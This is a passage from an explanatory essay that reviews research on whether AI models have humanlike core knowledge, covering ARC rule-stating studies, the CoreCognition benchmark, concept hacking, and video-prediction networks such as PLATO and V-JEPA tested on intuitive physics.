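By 2025, o3 could match that. Beger and colleagues, including Mitchell, wanted to know whether it did so by using the intended concepts. They gave all 480 test grids to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as digits and as images, with and without the ability to run Python code. Each model had to state the rule in words along with its output grid. The 2023 study had also collected rules from people, but only for grids they got right.

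The researchers sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits the examples without using that concept, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. One researcher classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed disagreements. In a separate check on 192 rules, pairs of researchers agreed 85% of the time.

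One puzzle shows why they needed these classes. The intended rule is to remove the top object and the bottom object, and here is what each solver gave:

| Solver | Stated rule | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top and bottom objects | Intended |
| Claude | Remove the topmost and bottommost colored regions | Intended |
| Gemini | Sort the shapes by size, then by color number, and remove the first two | Unintended |
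| o3 | Remove all the smallest objects | Incorrect |

Gemini's rule breaks ties by color number, although the numbers are arbitrary labels. The rule fits the examples but gives the wrong grid on the test.

In a puzzle about "above and below", o3 used the colors' numbers even more directly. The solver was supposed to notice that one color was out of place. Instead, o3's rule was to find the color with the largest number and use it to overwrite the other color above it. The rule worked because the stray color happened to have the larger number in both examples. It is the same kind of shortcut as "the larger number moves toward the smaller one".

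### How often the rule was the intended one

These are the results for digits, with Python available to the models. The last four columns divide the correct grids by the kind of rule the models gave with them.

| | Right grids | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
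| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Among the rules that could be classified, people gave the intended one 91% of the time, well ahead of every model. But nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or unclear. If none of these people had used the intended rule, people would have missed it in 26% of their right answers, about the same as o3's 27%. That is unlikely, since someone who solves a puzzle in the ordinary way may not bother to explain it. Still, the missing and unclear rules make people's lead over the models, 91% against 73% for o3, less certain.

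The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the people saw colored pictures and the models saw digits, so people couldn't exploit the numbers that stood for colors. The researchers acknowledge that people might take the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits, but nobody has tested this. People's rules also mentioned objects and shapes more often, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values. The format may explain part of this difference too, because a grid of digits is already divided into cells and rows.

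A follow-up experiment tested how the digits affect a newer model, GPT-5.2. The researchers replaced each digit with a symbol, such as ? for 1 and & for 2, which leaves the puzzles unchanged. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, the model's score fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. The model had seemed to reason well about grids, but these drops show that it was brittle. It may have relied on number shortcuts, or it may have practiced on so many ARC puzzles in digits that any other format was unfamiliar.

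### Does an unintended rule mean the concept is missing?

Gemini's rule for the top and bottom puzzle was unintended, but applying it would require finding connected shapes and comparing their sizes. Chollet's priors about objects and number include both abilities. Gemini used the wrong feature of the objects, which is a different error from failing to detect any objects.

Models also gave different rules from one run to the next. When the researchers ran 48 test grids three times, each model's rule fell into the same class in all three runs only about 55% of the time. Across all its runs on digits, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the test grids. So a single unintended rule is poor evidence that a model can't find the intended one. The better conclusion is that these models could use the right concepts but didn't do so reliably.

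The pattern of unintended rules across puzzle types further supports the core-knowledge explanation. Among the rules that fitted the examples, the average share of unintended ones was 30% for digits, 71% for puzzles about which shape lies on top of another, and 52% for puzzles about removing noise from a picture. The last two kinds depend on treating an object as whole when something covers or interrupts it, which is close to what Spelke says infants can do. In one of these puzzles, Claude was supposed to find the shape at the bottom of a stack, but it looked for the color that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. That rule works on the examples but would fail on a slightly different stack.

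Even when the models received images, which show depth better than digits do, 63% of their rules for stacked shapes were unintended, compared with an average of 27%. We would expect this clustering if the models of 2025 had a weak grasp of objects. The noise puzzles are less clear evidence of this, since they also require copying a large grid without a mistake, which models find hard for other reasons.

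### Right rules and wrong drawings

With images, the models' scores collapsed, but their rules were better than their drawings:

| With images and Python | Right grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colors. Such errors affected about half of o3's answers and three-quarters of Gemini's. Without Python, which let it use image-processing software, o3 got only 5.6% of the grids right. Weak perception therefore explains much of the failure. Gemini's score of 5.8% greatly understates how often it recognized the concept.

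Even the required answer format can make a model seem less capable than it is. When Claude worked from digits without Python, its score rose from 60.2% to 72.5% once the researchers accepted correct grids with extra brackets or other formatting mistakes.

### How far to trust a stated rule

Everything so far assumes that the rule a model states is related to how it found the answer. The researchers checked whether each stated rule would produce the model's grid, and it did in over 90% of cases. This shows that the stated rules usually fit the answers, but it can't identify the rule the model used, because different rules often produce the same grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row. Claude's stated rule was to choose the second smallest of the numbers that appear least often, which gave the same color.

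A stronger check is to have the model use the rule in several ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five uses of each rule:

1. Write a Python program that carries out the rule.
2. Judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it.
3. Make up a new example.
4. Repair an example that breaks the rule.
5. Work backward from an output grid to a possible input.

They used the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 50 new puzzles of their own. Mitchell lists this paper and the study of stated rules as forthcoming at NeurIPS 2026.

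| | ARC-AGI-1: right grid | ARC-AGI-1: all five uses | New puzzles: right grid | New puzzles: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 17% | 2% |

Part of this large drop is arithmetic, because a model that must pass five tests will fail more often than one that takes a single test. GPT-5.4's pass rates on the five individual tests ranged from 74% to 85% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had previously passed, the researchers found a failure 25.5% of the time when they tested five different uses and 20.2% of the time when they repeated one use five times. Much of the problem is therefore ordinary unreliability, and a smaller part is due to the variety of uses.

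We also don't know how well people would do on the five uses, because nobody tested them, and many people can't write Python. The team did keep a new puzzle only if at least one member had solved it. The pairs containing people's mistakes were the hardest to judge, and other people might miss those mistakes too. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort and are older than the best models of December 2026.

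Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradict their own rules. When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer in another test, the program matched that answer only 21% of the time on ARC-AGI-1. A low figure is expected, since a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer. The error rates after a model had written a correct program are more useful. By the researchers' counts, models misjudged 7% of pairs, made up a faulty example 16% of the time and failed to work backward 10% of the time. On the new puzzles, these figures were 19%, 40% and 30%. Each test was a separate conversation in which the model had to find the rule again, so the errors are more a sign of inconsistency between attempts than of failure to follow a rule it had just stated.

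### More test grids and a look inside

A model that has understood a rule should be able to apply it to any number of grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,600 new puzzles built around the ConceptARC concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best of the eight open reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. A right answer on one grid is therefore weak evidence that this model has understood the whole rule.

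Qwen3.5-27B did well on "center" and "above and below" but poorly on counting, ordering, and telling same from different. This only partly fits the core-knowledge explanation, since core knowledge doesn't include exact counting. Unlike the 2025 models, Qwen3.5-27B had no special trouble with stacked shapes, scoring 67% on them.

Another result favors the explanation based on training data. The researchers trained a small network from scratch on the three examples of each puzzle, and it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples of each puzzle, it did so in 58%, far more than any of the reasoning models. The network had no built-in knowledge of objects and was taught nothing about the physical world. It became more robust because it saw more examples of each rule. Needing that many examples isn't very intelligent by Chollet's standard, since three are enough to work out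 the intended rule, but the result shows that a system can overcome much of this brittleness without first acquiring core knowledge.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked for the concepts in the models' internal activity, so they didn't have to rely on what the models state. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activity after it had read a puzzle's examples, and measured how often two puzzles of the same kind produced more similar activity than two of different kinds. Chance is 50%. The figure was 73% for puzzles that shared an operation, such as recoloring, removing or moving objects, and still 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. It was 65% for puzzles that shared a ConceptARC concept, such as "inside and outside".

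So the model seems to represent what happens to the objects more clearly than the spatial idea a person would use to describe the puzzle. That might help explain why a model can produce the right grid but state an unintended rule. The researchers haven't shown that the model uses these representations to solve the puzzles, though. They suggest changing the model's internal activity directly to see whether the answer changes, as Sahin and colleagues did with stories about beliefs.

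## CoreCognition, a direct test of the core-knowledge explanation

An ARC puzzle can draw on several kinds of core knowledge at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which kind a model lacks. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested core abilities one at a time. They cite Mitchell's work and propose a similar hypothesis, that vision-language models fail at tasks people find effortless because they lack basic abilities that people have from early childhood. Their benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 abilities. They gave it to 230 models with 11 prompts.

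### Twelve abilities

The researchers turned each of the classic experiments they chose from developmental psychology into many new questions. To test object permanence, they made videos in which someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles the cups. The model then has to say where the ball is. They asked each multiple-choice question several times with the options in a different order, so a model couldn't gain by favoring the first option. Twenty people recruited online also answered the questions.

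Li and colleagues grouped the abilities by Piaget's stages of development. In his theory, children master the earliest group by about age two, begin to master the middle group at about seven, and reach the latest at 11 or 12. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, later gave the same questions to GPT-5. These are the percentages of right answers:

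| Stage | Ability | Guessing | People | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | Object boundaries | 39 | 86 | 87 | 79 | 84 |
| Earliest | Continuity | 26 | 79 | 63 | 64 | 69 |
| Earliest | Object permanence | 40 | 88 | 53 | 57 | 70 |
| Earliest | Spatial relations | 29 | 76 | 68 | 61 | 70 |
| Earliest | Perceptual constancy | 50 | 91 | 81 | 88 | 93 |
| Middle | Intuitive physics | 48 | 92 | 59 | 75 | 76 |
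| Middle | Perspective taking | 40 | 92 | 43 | 55 | 80 |
| Middle | Conservation | 48 | 89 | 70 | 78 | 96 |
| Middle | Categories within categories | 30 | 72 | 58 | 75 | 84 |
| Latest | Understanding intentions | 27 | 82 | 85 | 88 | 85 |
| Latest | Mechanical reasoning | 37 | 88 | 78 | 85 | 83 |
| Latest | Tool use | 22 | 92 | 97 | 98 | 99.6 |

GPT-4o beat people on tool use but did little better than guessing on perspective taking, or working out how something looks from another viewpoint. Models generally do worse on abilities that children acquire early than on those they acquire late, a pattern Li and colleagues call a core knowledge deficit.

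GPT-4o did worst on the middle stage rather than the earliest. Its average scores across the abilities in each stage were 71% on the earliest, 57% on the middle and 87% on the latest. People scored between 84% and 87% on all three.

It is also unclear how far the models trailed people. The paper's table gives an average human score of 87.0%, but the gaps quoted in its text imply 90.8%. Since o1 averaged 74.9%, it trailed people by either about 12 or about 16 points.

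Some abilities are easier to guess than others, so Li and colleagues divided each score by the score expected from guessing. That correction is misleading. By this measure people get 2.2 for object permanence and 4.1 for tool use, although they answered about 90% of both kinds of question correctly. Cai and colleagues use a better one:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On this scale, guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 1. People score 0.80 on permanence and 0.90 on tool use, while GPT-4o scores 0.21 and 0.96. The way the scores are calculated therefore does not explain GPT-4o's deficit on permanence.

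### Piaget's stages and Spelke's systems

Li and colleagues' list is broader than Spelke's. It includes conservation, which Piaget associated with schoolchildren. An example is understanding that pouring water into a wider glass doesn't change the amount. But the list has no category for infants' approximate sense of number.

Li and colleagues differ most from Spelke on other people's goals. They place the understanding of intentions in the latest stage, but Spelke says that even infants expect agents to have goals. By her account, the models' high scores on intentions are a success in core knowledge, so GPT-4o's record on core knowledge is mixed. It matched people on object boundaries and intentions but did badly on continuity and permanence. It seems to be weak mostly on objects that are partly or wholly out of sight.

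Even that conclusion needs care, because the questions demand more than infants can do. Li and colleagues deliberately made them harder than experiments with young children, reasoning that the models have the knowledge of educated adults in many fields. An infant who knows that a hidden ball still exists may lose track of it when someone shuffles the cups. A model that picks the wrong cup may have made the same mistake, so its error doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge that hidden objects still exist.

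The perspective questions also fit Spelke's list only loosely. One of Li and colleagues' examples asks whether a picture would look like a duck or a rabbit if someone turned it 90 degrees. Answering it requires mental rotation but no knowledge of other minds.

### Do larger models do better?

Li and colleagues tested whether these abilities improve as models get larger. For each ability, they fitted a straight line to the accuracy of models ranging from 1 billion to 110 billion weights. The slope estimates how much accuracy rises with size. They used 219 models in this analysis, having dropped 12 that gave too many unusable answers.

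For seven of the nine abilities in the two earlier stages, the slopes were significantly flatter than for the latest stage. The exceptions were perceptual constancy and categories within categories. The slope for perspective taking was negative, so larger models did worse. The researchers concluded that scaling alone can't give models core knowledge.

Larger models may score lower because they make the same mistake more consistently, rather than because they have less knowledge of other viewpoints. Many models scored below the 40% expected from guessing, including Gemini 1.5 Pro at 31% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 34%. Scoring reliably below chance requires a systematic error, such as always describing the scene from the camera's position.

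*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this habit. Models had to say what a monkey would see on a card, which meant rotating the card by 180 degrees. More than nine in ten models scored below chance, and about three-quarters of the errors gave the camera's view. Reading the card more accurately could lower the score of a model that always gives the camera's view, because it will be wrong whenever it reads the card correctly but will sometimes be right by luck when it misreads it.

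Models also differ in more than size. Developers often build a vision-language model by attaching an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, to an existing LLM. A larger version may have a much bigger LLM but the same encoder, so it may be better at reasoning but not at visual perception.

More recent results make the limit look less fixed. Cai and colleagues found that perspective-taking scores rose from 47% for GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, to 61% for GPT-5 mini and 80% for the full GPT-5. Across all abilities, GPT-5 averaged 84.4%, less than three points behind the human average in the table. The two teams' scores seem comparable, since their averages for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that both tested, differ by one point.

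Training data can also help. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, 2026) reports that models trained on a large collection of spatial examples outperformed GPT-5 at perspective taking on other benchmarks.

GPT-5 was still 18 points behind people on object permanence, 16 on intuitive physics and 12 on perspective taking. The permanence figure is rough because Cai and colleagues seem to have graded only about 40 answers per model, so a few lucky or unlucky answers could change the gap considerably. I infer the number of answers from the 12 permanence scores they list, all but one of which are multiples of 2.5%.

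GPT-5's near-human average also didn't carry over to harder spatial problems. On another benchmark in the same study, it got 91% of the questions about rotating flat figures right, about the same as people. On questions about rotating solid objects, it got 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while people's scores fell only to 79%.

### Reasoning and hints

Li and colleagues compared several open reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models and found no significant difference on ten of the 12 abilities. The reasoning models did worse at perspective taking and somewhat better at perceptual constancy, although the difference in perceptual constancy also missed the usual threshold for significance. If models fail because they answer too quickly, the reasoning models should have done better.

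OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, beat GPT-4o by 12 points on perspective taking and 17 on intuitive physics. Reasoning may not explain the whole gap, because the two models could differ in other ways.

The perspective-taking result in particular may be unreliable, because the paper's main table seems to contain mislabeled scores. Seven models, six of them listed as reasoning models, reverse the usual pattern, with high scores on perspective taking and very low ones on intentions. One of them, InternVL3-78B, is listed with 74% on perspective taking and 35% on intentions, but Cai and colleagues got 32% and 83% when they tested it. If the scores for these models are mislabeled, the same mistake may have affected the comparison.

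Most of the 11 prompts, which included a promise of a $200 tip and a request to think step by step, didn't improve accuracy. The best prompt described the concept behind the question and raised the average score by more than six points. Li and colleagues suggest that core knowledge is spread thinly across a model's weights because it is relevant to so much of the training data, and that describing the concept helps the model retrieve it.

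That explanation is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that the knowledge is absent. It is closer to the car wash result, where Claude chose driving much more often after it was told to state its task. A model that can retrieve knowledge only when someone names the concept will still be brittle, since users usually won't name it. But the remedy would be to help the model use the knowledge it already has, rather than to add more.

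The description might also give away the answer. A model told that quantities stay the same when their appearance changes can answer "the same" to a question about poured water without using the picture. Researchers could test this by adding the description to questions in which the amount does change. If the description helps a model retrieve the concept, the model should improve on both kinds of question. If it only makes the model more likely to answer "the same", the model should get worse on the questions in which the amount changes.

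### Concept hacking

Li and colleagues built altered questions of this kind for a different experiment, which they call concept hacking. It works like this:

1. They took a question from CoreCognition. One of them shows a bridge stretching out to sea and asks whether its actual width stays the same from near to far. It does, although the far end looks narrower.
2. They changed the picture so that the opposite answer became correct, and left the question and the rest of the scene alone. In the new picture, the bridge really does taper.
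3. They gave both versions to each model and compared its answers.

They made 45 such pairs and interpreted the four possible results as follows:

| Original picture | Altered picture | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model has the core knowledge |
| Right | Wrong | It relies on a shortcut |
| Wrong | Right | It lacks the core knowledge and is right by accident |
| Wrong | Wrong | It lacks the core knowledge |

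Most models did better than chance on both versions but worse than people. People scored about the same on the two versions, but almost no model did. One group of models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered pictures. Another group did the reverse.

When asked about the tapering bridge, for example, GPT-4o said that converging lines "create an illusion of decreasing width", which is right for the original picture but wrong for the altered one. Li and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a standard explanation for such pictures and wasn't basing its answer on what this one showed.

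This is good evidence of brittleness but a strange example of missing knowledge, because GPT-4o had some version of the concept of perceptual constancy and applied it where it didn't belong. *KidVis* (2026), a test of visual skills that most six- and seven-year-olds have, describes a similar problem in which models often report details that are correct for the kind of creature shown but absent from the picture. In both cases, the models seem to rely more on prior knowledge than on the image.

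The two kinds of error are also harder to tell apart than the table implies. Since the right answer flips when the picture is altered, a model that gives the same answer regardless of the picture will get exactly one version right. It counts as relying on a shortcut if that version is the original, and as lacking core knowledge if it is the altered one. A preference for "yes" could put a model in either category, depending on the question.

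Li and colleagues' conclusion about size goes beyond their results. They write that larger models do not move toward understanding, and that greater size makes their deficits and use of shortcuts worse. But they also report that models of all sizes appeared in both groups, and that the tendency to fail on altered pictures had no straightforward relation to size. In *Evaluating Multi-Modal Language Models Through Concept Hacking*, which reports an earlier version of the experiment with 209 models, Li (2025) concluded only that scaling neither supplies core knowledge nor reduces the use of shortcuts.

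Even that may not hold for every kind of shortcut. In *Chimera* (2025), larger models were slightly less likely to answer from the wording of the question and its options without using the picture.

### Missing concepts or poor eyesight?

A model could have the right concepts and still fail many of these questions because its vision is poor. If it can't judge how sharply the sides of the bridge converge, it can't tell the altered picture from the original, even if it understands size and distance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their questions also require language, counting and object recognition, and that they couldn't completely remove these demands.

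Tests designed to isolate vision suggest the problem is serious. *BabyVision* (2026) tests visual skills that children develop early and requires little language or factual knowledge. The best model got 49.7% right, compared with 94.1% for people. The researchers attribute much of the failure to visual detail that models lose when they translate a picture into words. Because a verbal answer might fail to show what a model can see, they also made a version in which models answer with an image.

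Models of late 2026 still have gaps in basic vision. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models attempted 2,876 questions three times each, and every model failed all three attempts at 461 of them (16%). GPT-6 Astra, added later, performed better overall than Qwen-3.8-Max but worse on color perception, which an infant's knowledge of solid objects wouldn't improve.

A low CoreCognition score under "object permanence" could come from weak object tracking or from poor perception of the picture. Replacing the picture with an accurate written description would help separate the two causes. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) uses descriptions in a similar way to estimate how many of a model's errors better perception would fix and how many better reasoning would fix. The researchers warn that the ability a benchmark is designed to assess may not be what limits a particular model.

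A description can give away the answer, though, for example by stating that the ball is still under the left-hand cup. A fair description would include only what is visible at each moment, so that the model has to work out where the ball must be, which is the ability the question was supposed to test.

### From deficits to brittleness

Even if the models of 2025 lacked some core knowledge, it would still be an open question whether this made them brittle. Li and colleagues' evidence on that is indirect. They found that, for most of the 12 abilities, models with high scores also did well on most of 26 public benchmarks. The exceptions were perspective taking and intuitive physics. Li and colleagues take the correlation as support for the view that core knowledge is essential to higher abilities.

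But some models are better than others at nearly everything. A company with more data and computing power will probably produce a model that is better at both recognizing objects and answering science questions, even if neither ability depends on the other.

Within CoreCognition, by contrast, permanence, continuity and spatial relations correlated only weakly with most of the later abilities. Li and colleagues argue that early abilities support later ones in people, so the weak correlations in models indicate that this foundation is missing. They could equally mean that a machine doesn't need the foundation. GPT-4o scored 97% on tool use and 53% on object permanence, which is hard to explain if its success at tool use depended on a grasp of permanence.

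In an example from *Do You See Me* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet misread important parts of a picture and still reached the right answer. A model can evidently succeed at a demanding task without the simpler ability a person would use.

Chance may also explain some of the weak correlations. When most models score close to guessing on an ability, much of the difference between their scores is luck, and luck on one set of questions doesn't predict success on another.

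Mitchell could reply that she would expect this if models use shortcuts to do well on advanced questions. If she is right, then of two models that do equally well on an advanced task, the one with more core knowledge should lose less accuracy when the task changes. Li and colleagues didn't test this, because their concept-hacking pairs alter the questions about core abilities, not the advanced tasks.

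The CoreCognition paper considers the objection that a machine might reach human-level intelligence without humanlike core knowledge. It replies that core knowledge may reflect principles of learning that recur in many intelligent creatures, including other animals, in which case it should emerge in capable machines too. GPT-5's higher scores are consistent with this, but equally consistent with its developers having trained it on more spatial problems.

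A stronger test would change only a model's core knowledge. Researchers could train one copy of an open model on hidden objects and unfamiliar viewpoints, and another on the same amount of unrelated visual material, then give both copies altered tasks that look nothing like the training, such as the stories about transparent containers or the walk to the car wash. If the first copy made fewer mistakes, that would be direct evidence that missing core knowledge causes brittleness. If it improved only on tasks that resemble its training, such as pictures of cups and balls, that would count against the explanation.

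## Learning physics from video, with and without built-in objects

CoreCognition tests a model's knowledge of objects through written questions, so a model can fail because it misunderstood the question. Psychologists avoid this problem with infants by measuring how long they look at an impossible event. AI researchers have adapted this method for networks that learn by predicting video. Some of these networks start with the scene divided into objects and others don't, so comparing them helps show whether designers have to build in knowledge of objects.

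### Measuring surprise

A network that predicts video is always slightly wrong. Researchers call the size of its error "surprise" and use it as the counterpart of how long an infant looks at an unexpected event.

1. They make two videos that match except for one event. In the possible video, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side. In the impossible one, it never comes out.
2. The network receives a few frames and predicts the following ones.
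3. The researchers measure how far the prediction is from what the video shows, move along a few frames and repeat.
4. They average these errors over each video. The network passes if its average error is larger for the impossible video.

A network that guesses will pass half the time. The videos have to match because some scenes are harder to predict than others. For example, a ball that rolls into view from the side causes a large prediction error even though nothing impossible has happened.

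Researchers at DeepMind made impossible videos by cutting up possible ones and rejoining the parts. The two sets therefore contained the same frames and the same pairs of neighboring frames. A network could tell them apart only by using information from further back in the video, such as whether a ball had gone behind a screen.

A larger error on the impossible event shows that the network's predictions fit the possible event better, but it doesn't show why. Researchers who study infants face the same difficulty, as the dispute over the drawbridge experiment showed.

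### DARPA's plan for an artificial infant

In 2018, DARPA was planning the program that Mitchell later described on the Mindscape podcast. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018) proposed two ways to give machines common sense. One system would read the web "like a research librarian" and answer questions about everyday facts. The other would learn from experience like a child and form models of objects, agents and places.

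Gunning listed milestones that children reach by 18 months, with the psychological research behind each. For example, infants learn that objects persist behind a screen, that unsupported objects fall, and that agents act efficiently. He proposed to measure a machine's surprise at impossible events, then test whether it could learn about a new object and solve problems. Teams could choose how much knowledge to build in.

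The list also has the weaknesses of the infant research it draws on. Its milestone about judging who helps and who hinders cited Hamlin, but 37 laboratories later failed to reproduce Hamlin's best-known finding.

Final scores against the milestones are hard to find, so it isn't clear how much the program achieved. AI companies have since pursued both ideas on a much larger scale. LLMs learned everyday facts from the web, and DeepMind and Meta built networks that learned physics from video. Gunning cited earlier DeepMind work that used the surprise test, so the test didn't originate with DARPA.

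### PLATO, which starts with objects

DeepMind's PLATO, published in 2022, gets a lot of help. Each video frame comes with a mask that marks which pixels belong to which object, and each object keeps the same label from frame to frame. PLATO then works as follows:

1. One network compresses the picture of each object into a code of 16 numbers.
2. A memory stores the codes of every object over the preceding frames.
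3. A second network calculates how the objects affect one another and predicts each object's code in the next frame.

PLATO has to learn how objects move and interact. It trained on 300,000 short computer-generated videos of blocks and balls that rolled, fell, collided and went into containers. The test events never appeared in these videos.

For comparison, the researchers built versions that compressed the whole scene into a single code. The stronger of these had as many numbers for describing a scene as PLATO, and about four million more weights for predicting motion. These are the percentages of tests passed:

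| Principle | PLATO | Without objects |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity: objects move along unbroken paths | 89% | 71% |
| Inertia: moving objects don't change direction for no reason | 73% | 69% |
| Solidity: objects don't pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Persistence: hidden objects still exist | 68% | 51% |
| Unchangeableness: objects keep properties such as shape | 66% | 49% |

The version without objects varied so much between training runs that even its 69% on inertia wasn't reliably better than guessing. PLATO needed more than the masks to succeed, since it showed no surprise effect until the researchers trained the part that predicts motion.

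Planning can't explain the difference here, as it can in the Breakout experiment. The psychologist Susan Hespos, who wrote a commentary on the work, told Scientific American that learning from experience "goes far. But only so far."

PLATO did about as well when the researchers trained its motion predictor on only 50,000 videos. They described this as 28 hours of visual experience, or about two seconds per video, but their figure of 52 days for all 300,000 videos works out to about 15 seconds per video. The number of videos is therefore a better guide to the amount of training than the number of hours.

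Without retraining, PLATO also passed altered-task tests from another research group, which used new shapes such as rabbits and bowling pins. In two versions of the drawbridge experiment, its error was larger for the impossible event 97% and 79% of the time. It also passed 76.5% of tests in which a ball seemed to get past a solid wall.

In early trials, PLATO's designers used training videos that were much more like the tests, and the version without objects came closer to PLATO's performance. The division into objects seemed to help most when the test differed from the training. The designers reported this only informally, but we would expect it if knowledge of objects makes a system less brittle.

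PLATO had perfect masks and very simple scenes, however. Outside a simulation, a system has to find the objects for itself.

### V-JEPA, which starts without them

Yann LeCun, who had argued against Marcus for as little built-in structure as possible, was part of a team at Meta that tested a network with no built-in objects. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used V-JEPA, which learns from ordinary video by filling in missing parts:

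1. A program takes a clip of up to three seconds and hides large blocks of it.
2. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the visible parts into lists of numbers called a representation.
3. A second network uses these to predict the representation of the hidden parts.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the correct representation.
5. An algorithm adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

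V-JEPA never has to reproduce the pixels, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as exactly how leaves move in the wind. For the surprise test, the researchers hide the future frames instead of blocks of the video.

V-JEPA passed 98% of the tests in IntPhys, a benchmark of simple simulated scenes. It passed 66% in GRASP, which covers more principles, and 62% in InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes. A network that predicts pixels did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did two vision-language models, which had to identify the impossible video in a pair.

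Untrained networks are a useful control because they sometimes beat 50% by exploiting accidental differences between the videos. Garrido and colleagues compared 20 of them with five smaller V-JEPA networks trained on online tutorials:

| Principle and benchmark | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Permanence, IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Continuity, IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Constant shape, IntPhys | 84% | 52% |
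| Support, GRASP | 98% | 58% |
| Gravity, GRASP | 75% | 55% |
| Permanence, GRASP | 71% | 54% |
| Continuity, GRASP | 65% | 55% |
| Inertia, GRASP | 62% | 54% |
| Permanence, InfLevel | 72% | 53% |

Training made no significant difference to the scores for constant color, solidity and collision in GRASP, or for gravity and solidity in InfLevel. The InfLevel failures may be due to poor memory. In those tests, an earlier part of the video shows whether a container has a bottom, and V-JEPA can process only a few seconds at a time. Poor memory doesn't explain the failures on solidity and collision in GRASP.

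V-JEPA thus learned something like Spelke's continuity principle but showed little sign of learning how objects affect one another on contact. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a system may have to handle objects to learn about them.

The full set of tutorials contained about 15 years of video. When trained on only 128 hours of it, V-JEPA still passed more than 70% of the tests for each principle in IntPhys. A baby is awake for that long in its first few weeks. But the researchers kept the total training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the network went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times.

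The choice of training video also mattered. A network trained only on short clips of actions such as throwing or uncovering something did little better than chance.

Garrido and colleagues also report that V-JEPA matched or beat people on IntPhys. When it judged single videos instead of pairs, this result depended on how they measured surprise. On object permanence, V-JEPA's error rate was 19% when they used its largest prediction error in each video and 38% when they used the average. People's error rate was 24%. For most of the other tests, the researchers also chose the number of past frames that gave the best score for each principle. Scores fell when they used one setting throughout, but V-JEPA still did better than chance.

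The researchers conclude that a machine can learn to understand intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. I think they are right about permanence, continuity and constant shape in simple scenes. V-JEPA has some built-in structure, since it keeps track of where and when each patch of video occurs, but none of it is specific to objects. PLATO's comparison version must have failed for some reason besides its lack of built-in objects, because V-JEPA also lacked them and did well.

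V-JEPA did better on IntPhys than an earlier system that used object masks. When tested on pairs of videos, it made errors on 0.3% of the object permanence tests, compared with 12% for the earlier system. These results don't settle whether human infants are born with knowledge about objects, because a machine may acquire that knowledge differently.

### The same principles in harder scenes

Four months later, a group at Meta that included several of the same researchers published a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,416 realistic videos cover permanence, continuity, solidity and whether objects keep their properties. Objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks, sometimes because the camera turns away.

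The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and the ball either changes course or doesn't. It should change course only if there is a brick, so each movement is possible in one scene and impossible in the other. A network therefore can't succeed just by learning that one of the movements looks odd.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, overall | IntPhys 2, held-out videos |
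|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos, 4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |

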